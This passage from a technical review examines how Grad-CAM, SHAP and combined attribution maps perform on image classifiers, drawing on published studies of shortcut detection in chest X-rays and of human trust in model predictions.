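The product can be misleading even when the two maps agree perfectly. If the heatmap is proportional to the SHAP values, the product is proportional to their squares, so a region with twice the credit of another seems to have four times as much.

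Multiplying the two maps removes both false and true marks, because the product is zero wherever either map is zero. If each method marks 20% of the irrelevant regions and misses 20% of the relevant ones, and their errors are independent, the product marks only 4% of the irrelevant regions but misses 36% of the relevant ones. This tradeoff may be acceptable for drawing a box around an object, but it is a poor one for finding shortcuts.

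### Grad-CAM with layer-wise relevance propagation

Dhore, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Explainable AI*, measured what a product of this kind gains. Their fine-grained method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They compute a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, subtract a threshold that the user chooses, and set all negative results to zero. Then they rescale the heatmap, multiply it by the LRP values and blur the product. On VGG-16 the scores were:

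| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | LRP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | higher | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Localisation | higher | 0.746 | 0.518 | 0.560 |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the image | lower | 0.216 | 1.324 | 1.165 |
| Sparseness | higher | 0.422 | 0.629 | 0.836 |

On a fifth measure, the difference between the maps for two classes, the hybrid also scores between its components. Dhore and colleagues point out that the hybrid does better than at least one component on every measure, but any score between the two meets that standard. The hybrid beats the better component only on sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Setting most of the image to zero raises sparseness almost automatically. Masking and blurring also reduce LRP's faithfulness score by more than half.

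The same paper applies the mask to Deep SHAP, sampled Shapley values and several other methods, but only for one photograph of a fly. Dhore and colleagues judged by eye that only the LRP version was comprehensible, so they reported no scores for SHAP with a Grad-CAM mask.

### Using the heatmap to choose where to look closely

A heatmap can also reduce the computation SHAP needs without changing any SHAP value afterwards. Suppose three cells of a 7 × 7 heatmap stand out. The user divides each into four squares, which gives 12 features, and treats the other 46 cells together as a 13th. Thirteen features have 8,192 coalitions, which take about eight seconds to evaluate at a thousand images per second. Treating all 49 cells as separate features would take about 18,000 years.

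The Shapley values for these 13 features are exact and satisfy completeness. The user loses the detail outside the bright cells, but the evidence there still appears as a single number. If that number is large, the heatmap has missed something, and the user can divide up the rest of the image as well. (A small number is less informative, because positive and negative evidence may cancel.)

The rest of the image needs to be treated as a feature instead of being left visible throughout. If the background of the horse photograph is always visible, the two parts of the horse are the only features. The head gets (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 and the rest of the horse gets (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. These still sum to 0.8, because the background alone doesn't raise the probability, so the total doesn't reveal that the horse has been credited with the 0.067 that belonged to the background.

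*XRAI* (2019) does the reverse and builds a coarse map from a fine one. It computes Integrated Gradients for every pixel, divides the image into segments of several sizes, and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest average attribution to the map. The region borders therefore come from the image rather than the network's feature maps. In an example with a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted one eye and the area around it, whereas XRAI highlighted both eyes and the snout separately.

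Pooling pixels reduces noise. If the errors in single pixels are independent, averaging over a segment of 1,024 pixels makes the typical error 32 times smaller. But pooling can also cancel real detail, as in the retinal lesions. If a lesion has 100 edge pixels with attributions of +0.01 each and 300 interior pixels with −0.003 each, its total is 0.1, although the edges contributed 1.

*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) uses XRAI to explain a model that predicts whether an element on a phone screen is tappable, and describes further drawbacks. XRAI's values are not comparable between screens, whereas Deep SHAP's are, because they satisfy completeness. Users also needed practice to read the maps. A bright region affects the prediction for a particular button, but may not be tappable itself.

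Pooling or blurring a fine map is much simpler than building a hybrid, so it makes a good control. Rao and colleagues found that heavy blurring alone was enough for Integrated Gradients to overtake Grad-CAM on VGG19. If a hybrid beats both its components but not a blurred version of the fine map, it has gained nothing from the coarse map.

### When averaging helps

Averaging keeps evidence that only one method finds, but at reduced strength. In the horse example, scaling the heatmap to the same total as the SHAP values gives 0.667, 0.133 and 0, and averaging the two sets gives 0.567, 0.2 and 0.033. The background keeps half of its SHAP credit instead of losing all of it. The averages sum to 0.8, as the SHAP values do, only because the heatmap was scaled to that total. A heatmap doesn't measure amounts of probability.

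Whether the average is more accurate depends on how much the errors cancel. Suppose that removing a region lowers the class score by 10, and that two attributions predict falls of 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9. The average predicts 10.5, with a squared error of only 0.25, because one prediction was too low and the other too high. If the predictions are 12 and 13, both too high, the squared errors are again 4 and 9, but the average of 12.5 has a squared error of 6.25, which is worse than the better method's 4.

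Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove a general version of this. Let $\phi^i$ be the attributions from method $i$, and $\phi^\omega$ their average with weights $\omega_i$ that are not negative and sum to 1. If $Q$ is the expected squared error, then

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i Q(\phi^i)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\omega_i\,\lVert\gamma(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\rVert^2\right]$$

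where $\gamma$ picks out what the test compares, such as the total attribution of the removed region. The last term measures how much the methods disagree. In the two examples, the formula gives 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25 and 6.5 − 0.25 = 6.25. It guarantees that the average is at least as good as the methods are on average, but not that it is as good as the best one.

Adding more methods reduces only the errors that they don't share. If every method has the same error $b$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the average of $k$ methods has an expected squared error of

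$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}$$

With $b=2$ and $s=3$, this falls from 13 for one method to 6.25 for four, but never below 4. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all marked the blind strip that the network could not use, so their average would mark it too. Decker and colleagues recommend combining a diverse set of methods for this reason.

Some combination rules make an error worse when the methods share it. Decker and colleagues describe a rule by Rieger and Hansen that divides each feature's average score by the standard deviation between methods plus a small constant. This gives less weight to features on which the methods disagree. Suppose two methods both give 0.4 to an irrelevant region, but give 0.9 and 0.5 to a relevant one. With a constant of 0.1, the irrelevant region scores higher, at 0.4/0.1 = 4 compared with 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 for the relevant one.

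### Fitting the weights to each prediction

Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction. They test faithfulness by replacing random pixels with blurred ones and comparing the change in the prediction with the change the attributions imply. The squared difference is called infidelity. They find the weights that minimise it on 50 such samples, then measure it on 200 new ones. The combination can't do worse than the best single method on the first 50 samples, because all the weight can go to that method, but it could do worse on the new ones.

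They combined seven methods, including Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM. The infidelity on the new samples, where lower is better, was:

| Network | Gradient SHAP | Grad-CAM | Best of the seven | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.846 | 2.646 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 3.196 | 2.922 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.509 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
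| DeiT | 0.512 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, while the fitted weights beat it on all five by 7% to 13%. This is good evidence that combining coarse and fine maps can improve faithfulness. However, the pool also contained two other CAM methods and three other gradient methods, so the results don't show how much combining only Grad-CAM and Gradient SHAP would improve on either one.

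No fixed set of weights would suit every image and network, because the best weight for a method often ranged from 0 to 1 between images, and the favoured methods differed between networks. When Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, sparser maps received higher weights for photographs with small objects. Decker and colleagues also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, so the combined maps lose the signs and totals that distinguish SHAP.

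The gains also depend on the measure. A separate experiment on ResNet18 with seven gradient methods removed the top 10% of pixels and computed the ROAD score, where lower is better. Weights fitted for faithfulness scored −2.66, worse than Guided Backpropagation alone at −3.09, while weights fitted for robustness scored −3.36. Guided Backpropagation was the best single method, even though its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. If such maps score well on a measure, combination weights fitted to that measure will favour them too.

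### Choosing and grading with the same measure

Selecting a combination by its score makes that score less reliable as a measure of quality. In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) add up heatmaps from several CAM methods and keep only the pixels with the highest totals. They tested 64 combinations of methods and many thresholds for a given image, class and network, and used ROAD both to choose among them and to report the result. Even if 64 combinations were equally good and their scores differed only through independent random noise, the best score would typically be more than two standard deviations above the average.

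For the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, MetaCAM scored 0.393 on a version of ROAD in which higher is better, while 11 single methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. But the single-method heatmaps had no threshold. When Kaczmarek and colleagues gave each heatmap its best threshold, the scores improved, but MetaCAM still led. They report this fairer comparison only as a graph.

The best combination initially scored 0.295 on this photograph. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314. Adding EigenCAM, which marked the dog instead of the cat, raised it to the 0.393 that the abstract reports. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels with the strongest consensus. But random noise contains no information about the network, so the first increase more likely comes from the selection than from a better explanation. Choosing the combination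 with one measure and grading it with another would reduce this problem.

Azam, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2025), in *Unified graph-based framework for visual explainability in convolutional neural networks*, instead combine Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients in a graph. They divide both maps into the same regions, typically the four quarters of the image, and make each region a node. To weight the link between two regions, they multiply the regions' values within each map, average the products, and add the two maps' averages. They interpret the links as dependencies, but two regions with high values get a strong link even if the network simply adds up their evidence. The tests require a pixel map, and they don't explain in their description of the method how to turn the graph back into one.

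They compared the method with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet. Two of their measures, pixel flipping and ROAD, remove the pixels that a map ranks highest, and lower scores are better on both:

| Network | Pixel flipping, best component | Pixel flipping, graph method | ROAD, best component | ROAD, graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0432 | 0.0364 | 0.2720 | 0.2427 |
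| VGG19 | 0.0565 | 0.0512 | 0.2560 | 0.2987 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.0984 | 0.0956 | 0.5333 | 0.5733 |

The graph method did best on pixel flipping for all three networks but had the worst ROAD score of the four methods on VGG19 and DenseNet201.

Azam and colleagues also compared the graph method with a plain average of its two components. The graph method placed more of its attribution on the object (0.89 against 0.79), but Integrated Gradients alone placed even more there (0.99). The table for this comparison has no measure of faithfulness, but in the text they report that averaging lowers one such measure, sufficiency, by 8.1% compared with the graph method. But elsewhere they report a sufficiency of 0.0000 for the graph method on ResNet18, the network whose scores appear in the table, and a score of zero can't fall by 8.1%.

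Elangovan and Ting object to merging conflicting explanations at all, including in frameworks such as AGREE (Pirie et al., 2023), which weights attributions from different methods. They would rather check, before a model goes into use, whether its explanations depend on the method. Their objection is a strong one because an average hides disagreement. A region can score 0.5 because both methods gave it 0.5, or because one gave it 0.9 and the other 0.1. Reporting the spread between methods along with the average would distinguish the two cases.

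## Do these explanations help developers find faults?

Maps can help a developer confirm that a network uses a suspected shortcut. They are much less useful for discovering one that nobody suspects, and they reveal little about most other faults. Even a convincing map only provides a hypothesis, which the developer has to test by changing the image and running the network again.

### What a map could reveal

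*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on four faults: a shortcut, wrong labels in the training data, weights accidentally reset to random values, and images unlike the training data.

Saliency maps are best suited to finding shortcuts. Accuracy on test images often fails to reveal shortcuts because a cue that correlates with the label in the training data can also produce high accuracy on test data of the same kind (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). A coarse heatmap can show that a network responds to the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs. SHAP can then show how much the corner contributed and whether it raised or lowered the network's output.

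Wrong labels are harder to find because a map explains a class score, not whether the label was right. If someone labels a photograph of a dog "bird" and the network memorises it, the heatmap for "bird" may well mark the dog, and SHAP would divide the score among parts of the dog.

If a layer's weights are reset, as in the randomisation tests, a faithful map should change. But a developer needs an earlier map to notice the change, and the reset also ruins the predictions, which are easier to spot as wrong.

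Images unlike the training data may produce maps that look normal. A network trained on handwritten digits still gives scores to a picture of a shoe, and both methods will produce maps for those scores. Grad-CAM also rescales its maps, which hides how weak the evidence is.

### Tests on deliberately faulty networks

Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients (essentially Gradient SHAP) but not Grad-CAM. To create a shortcut, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labeled 97% of them with the matching animal, so it had learned the shortcut.

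They then measured the maps' structural similarity to two ideal maps, where 1 means identical. The first ideal map marked the whole background and nothing else. The second also left out the animal, but weighted the background by the map the method produced for the background alone. For unfamiliar images, they compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on digits.

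| Comparison | Kernel SHAP | Expected Gradients | Range of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, similarity to whole background | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| Shortcut, similarity to weighted background | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Clothing, similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| Clothing, rank correlation between the same maps | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.51 |

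Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the background shortcut. That seems right for most of them, including both versions of SHAP, but the scores need careful interpretation. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, had the highest similarity to the weighted background (0.98) and one of the lowest to the whole background (0.08). Its maps for the clothing and digit networks also had a similarity of 0.92, so they may look alike whatever the network has learned.

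The clothing results show why looking at maps is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. With Expected Gradients, the two networks' maps looked fairly similar even though their pixel rankings were unrelated, and a developer looking at the maps would see only the similarity. Comparing the rankings may not reliably detect unfamiliar images either, since noise alone can lower a rank correlation. Comparing two networks that were both trained on clothing would show how much of the difference is normal.

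In a test for wrong labels, 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data were flipped, and each map was compared with the map for the same image from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps gave little sign of the error. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the network's errors, looked more promising. In a small trial with 50 wrongly labelled images, ranking the training set by this estimate meant checking 11% of it on average.

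### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one type of map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell. The median ratings for three of the five models were:

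| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. People also rejected a model with a reset final layer and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. In all these cases except the shortcut, they judged the model mainly by its wrong predictions rather than by the maps.

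When the model had the shortcut, most people said that the map failed to highlight what they expected. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps led people to rate this model lower, although some still recommended it. Integrated Gradients didn't help, since the average rating with its maps was higher for the model with the shortcut (3.05) than for the model without a fault (2.81).

The study provides little evidence about finding a few wrong labels, because the faulty model was trained on entirely random labels and participants could recognize it from its predictions. They also knew what dogs look like, so they could judge the predictions themselves. People who cannot do this might rely more on the maps.

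### Hospital cues in pneumonia detection

Chest X-rays provide more realistic examples, because nobody deliberately added the shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well by recognising which hospital an image came from.

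They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, so they could find out which features revealed it. The network was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. Its 7 × 7 CAM heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 heatmap cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% probability.

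These heatmaps explain the hospital network, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the same cues. Zech and colleagues tested that by training new pneumonia networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how it was divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
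|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was predictive of pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the same hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. It doesn't show that they used the token, because the experiment changed the mix of patients without altering the images.

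### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 detection

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) changed the images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Following earlier COVID-19 studies, they took positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so their networks could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

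The researchers explained the classifiers' predictions with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative training images as the baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that show left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but also the letters and the image borders. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the new class. But each conversion changed many things at once, so the test didn't show which changes affected the classification.

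The decisive test was to exchange the left or right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence:

| Change to the X-ray | Change in log odds | Share of random patches with a larger effect |
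|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the reported p-values. A change of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. These results are for individual images, so they show that markers can have a huge effect, but not how often they do. The controls matter because any pasted patch could disturb the network.

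The pneumonia study used coarse maps and the COVID-19 study used fine-grained ones, but both types highlighted the markers. Neither study tested whether a second type of map would have revealed more.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, the networks used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. Testing on outside data therefore can't replace testing particular cues.

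### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In both X-ray studies, the researchers were looking for shortcuts and knew that markers were likely candidates. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied developers who lacked that knowledge. The team trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

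To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class with the shortcut. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. This test needs no explanation method, but the developer must know what to insert.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but neither Grad-CAM nor SHAP. Integrated Gradients is the closest to SHAP. Its maps had the following similarity to an ideal map that marks only the shortcut:

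| Network and image | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag, image has the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Network ignores the tag, image has the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Network uses the blur, image has the blur | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network used it, but for dogs they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. With plain gradients, the normal dog network's map resembled the ideal map slightly more than the tag-using network's map did (0.76 against 0.71). So a developer who sees a bright tag on such a map can't conclude that the network uses it.

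If the developer happens to look only at images without the tag, there is nothing in the corner to mark. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such images from faulty and normal networks and concluded that the methods did not reveal the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly for Integrated Gradients, where the similarity between the maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and the maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

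SHAP could in principle reveal a missing tag if its baseline includes tagged images. If the tag adds 2 to the class score and half of the baseline images have it, then in a simple additive network, the region where the tag would be gets an attribution of −1 in an image without it. A negative value in an empty corner would be a useful warning. Grad-CAM's ReLU would hide negative evidence, and the black baseline that Adebayo and colleagues used for Integrated Gradients contains no tag.

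They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested lists of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely don't use the model) to 5 (definitely use it), were:

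| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than people who saw no explanation. The maps made them less confident in the model, but not enough to reject it. The warning didn't change the median ratings with SmoothGrad. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, probably because TCAV can directly test a specific suspected cause.

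*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation in this setting. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about the fault, but a person still has to notice it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports user tests in which attribution maps were sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

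A developer also has to choose a method before knowing what it will reveal. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests choosing by faithfulness tests. In its tests on a network with a planted shortcut, a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients scored better than the ordinary one. Such tests may help developers exclude poor methods, but they don't identify which images to inspect.

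### Testing a marker in the corner

Suppose a hospital's X-rays are 224 × 224 pixels and have a 20 × 20 pixel marker near the upper left corner. The marker lies inside a single 32 × 32 cell of the Grad-CAM heatmap and takes up 39% of it. If the cell is bright, the developer knows to look at the corner. But the cell also contains some of the black border and perhaps part of a shoulder, and its receptive field extends even further.

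SHAP can separate the marker from the border if they are different features, but automatic segmentation may not split them. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images. Outlining the marker by hand is safer. The marker, the rest of the corner and the rest of the X-ray then form three features, which require only eight coalitions. If the marker gets +2.4 and the rest of the corner +0.1, the model is more likely to be relying on the marker.

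The next step is to test it:

1. Remove the marker by filling its place with the surrounding background, and measure the change in the class score.
2. Copy the marker to the same place on X-rays that don't have it, preferably from patients without the disease.
3. Repeat both changes with random patches of the same size, to find out how much any alteration affects the score.

Doing this on a few hundred X-rays shows how often the marker changes a prediction, which a single example cannot. The results can be read as follows, where "no change" means no more than with random patches:

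| Removing the marker | Adding the marker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score rises | The network uses the marker |
| No change | Score rises | The network can use the marker, but other cues in the original X-rays make it unnecessary |
| Score falls | No change | The marker works only together with other features, or the fill caused the fall |
| No change | No change | The marker is probably not a shortcut |

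X-rays may contain redundant cues. In the NIH images, most heatmap cells were each enough to identify the hospital, so removing the token might have had little effect on a network that relied on the hospital. For the same reason, retraining the network on X-rays without markers may only lead it to use another cue, so the developer should repeat the tests afterwards.

Once someone suspects the marker, they can run these tests without a map. Grad-CAM and SHAP can contribute by helping someone notice the marker in the first place, but the maps in the 2022 study performed worst at this task.

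### Looking at many images

A developer who looks at only a few maps can easily miss a rare shortcut. If 2% of X-rays have the marker, a random sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of including at least one that does. The developer also has to explain the right class, because a marker that supports "pneumonia" may not appear on the heatmap for another diagnosis.

Averaging heatmaps helps if the shortcut is always in the same place. Suppose the developer marks the five brightest of the 49 cells on each heatmap. If every cell were equally likely to be among them, the corner cell would be marked on about 10 of 100 heatmaps. If it is marked on 60, the corner is worth testing. Comparing the results for different hospitals helps avoid mistaking the method's general tendency to highlight that cell for a shortcut.

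Averaging heatmaps hides markers that change position between images, and it can hide a shortcut that affects only a small group of images. Grouping similar heatmaps works better in these cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the aeroplane shortcut, which they had missed by eye. With SHAP, developers can also outline the marker on every image, add up the attribution inside each outline, and average the totals, which works wherever the marker appears.

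Developers can also average the images themselves. DeGrave and colleagues did this for each of their four collections and found clear differences in the markers and borders. Such differences reveal possible shortcuts before anyone has trained a network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a set of tools that summarises large collections and selects X-rays for people to check. But a difference in the data doesn't prove that a particular network uses it.

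### Faults with no location

Some shortcuts affect the whole image. If X-rays of sick patients have higher contrast, that contrast appears equally in the lungs, ribs and shoulders. A network may detect it most easily at the edges of the lungs, and the map would then mark the same area that a doctor considers important.

Zech and colleagues found a similar problem within Mount Sinai. A network classified portable X-rays as coming from a ward or the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The emergency department used scanners from another manufacturer, and its images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

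In the 2022 study, even a blur limited to the background was hard to find, and Integrated Gradients scored at most 0.31. The bamboo and sky backgrounds in the 2020 study were much easier to find. Location alone doesn't explain the difference, since all of these shortcuts were in the background. A blurred area has far fewer edges and bright details for a map to mark than bamboo does.

SHAP has another problem if it hides regions by blurring them and the shortcut is also blur. Hiding a region of a sharp image then adds some of the shortcut, so the attributions show where blurring had the most effect, not which parts of the original image supported the prediction.

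Testing the effect of a whole-image property, such as contrast, requires changing the whole image. A developer can raise or lower the contrast of every X-ray by 20%, or blur them all slightly, and see whether the predictions change. The developer can also use SHAP with contrast, sharpness and the marker as separate features, and typical values from the training data as the baseline. The attributions would then show which property was responsible instead of a place in the image, but only for properties that the developer thought to include.

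*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data. It uses networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness, and checks whether their output also separates COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays. If it does, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

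## Do these explanations help people decide when to trust a prediction?

A developer can look at hundreds of maps before changing the network, but a radiologist who uses it must decide whether to accept a single prediction with only the scan and perhaps one map. In some experiments heatmaps have helped people with decisions like this, but the evidence that they help people reject wrong predictions is much weaker.

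### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Reported trust is what people say about a model, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how often they accept its predictions. Appropriate reliance means accepting the correct predictions and rejecting the wrong ones. These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of a classifier that is right in 80 of 100 cases:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
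|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Correct predictions accepted, of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 84 | 80 |

People trust the classifier more with the map and accept 12 more predictions, but 8 of those 12 are wrong. They make 80 correct decisions, the same number they would have made by accepting every prediction without looking. The map would have seemed successful in a survey that measured only trust.

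Whether extra reliance pays off depends on the classifier. If it is right with probability $p$, and the map raises the acceptance of correct predictions by $\Delta a$ and of wrong ones by $\Delta b$, the share of right decisions changes by

$$p\,\Delta a-(1-p)\,\Delta b$$

In the table, $\Delta a$ is 5 percentage points and $\Delta b$ is 40, so overall accuracy changes by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4 points. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, the same map would raise accuracy by 2.75 points, even though people would be just as bad at spotting errors. Overall accuracy can therefore hide inappropriate reliance, so experiments need to report results for correct and wrong predictions separately.

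Many studies measure only how much trust people report. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three pathologists rated how much they agreed that seeing Grad-CAM increased their trust in the prediction. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviews seven medical imaging studies, four of which found that explanations raised perceived trust. More trust is not always better, since people should trust an AI less when its advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice.

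### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 online workers each. In one, workers saw photographs of birds with a prediction and its Grad-CAM heatmap, but not the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions are correct, workers with these rates judge 52.6% of them correctly, barely better than chance. On ImageNet, workers believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

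Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it. However, nobody made the same judgement without a heatmap, and without a class name either, they would have had nothing to judge. The result shows that the heatmaps hardly helped workers find errors, but it doesn't show that they caused the excess trust, because the workers may have been inclined to believe the predictions anyway.

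In a harder task, workers saw four heatmaps for the same bird, each for a different species, and had to choose the correct species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also had to identify the species the classifier had predicted, and did so correctly in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore gave workers some information about what the classifier had predicted, as a faithful explanation should, but almost none about whether the prediction was wrong.

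*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that these ratings differ greatly from person to person. It also objects to how HIVE presents prototype models, which classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. This second objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

Explanations had done little for workers' accuracy, but workers still liked them. They wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it.

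### People and classifier as a team

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, included a group without explanations. They asked 320 lay people to accept or reject predictions by ResNet-34 for photographs from ImageNet or a collection of dog breeds. Everyone saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. One group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another got a heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object and takes no account of the classifier. The average accuracy was:

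| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

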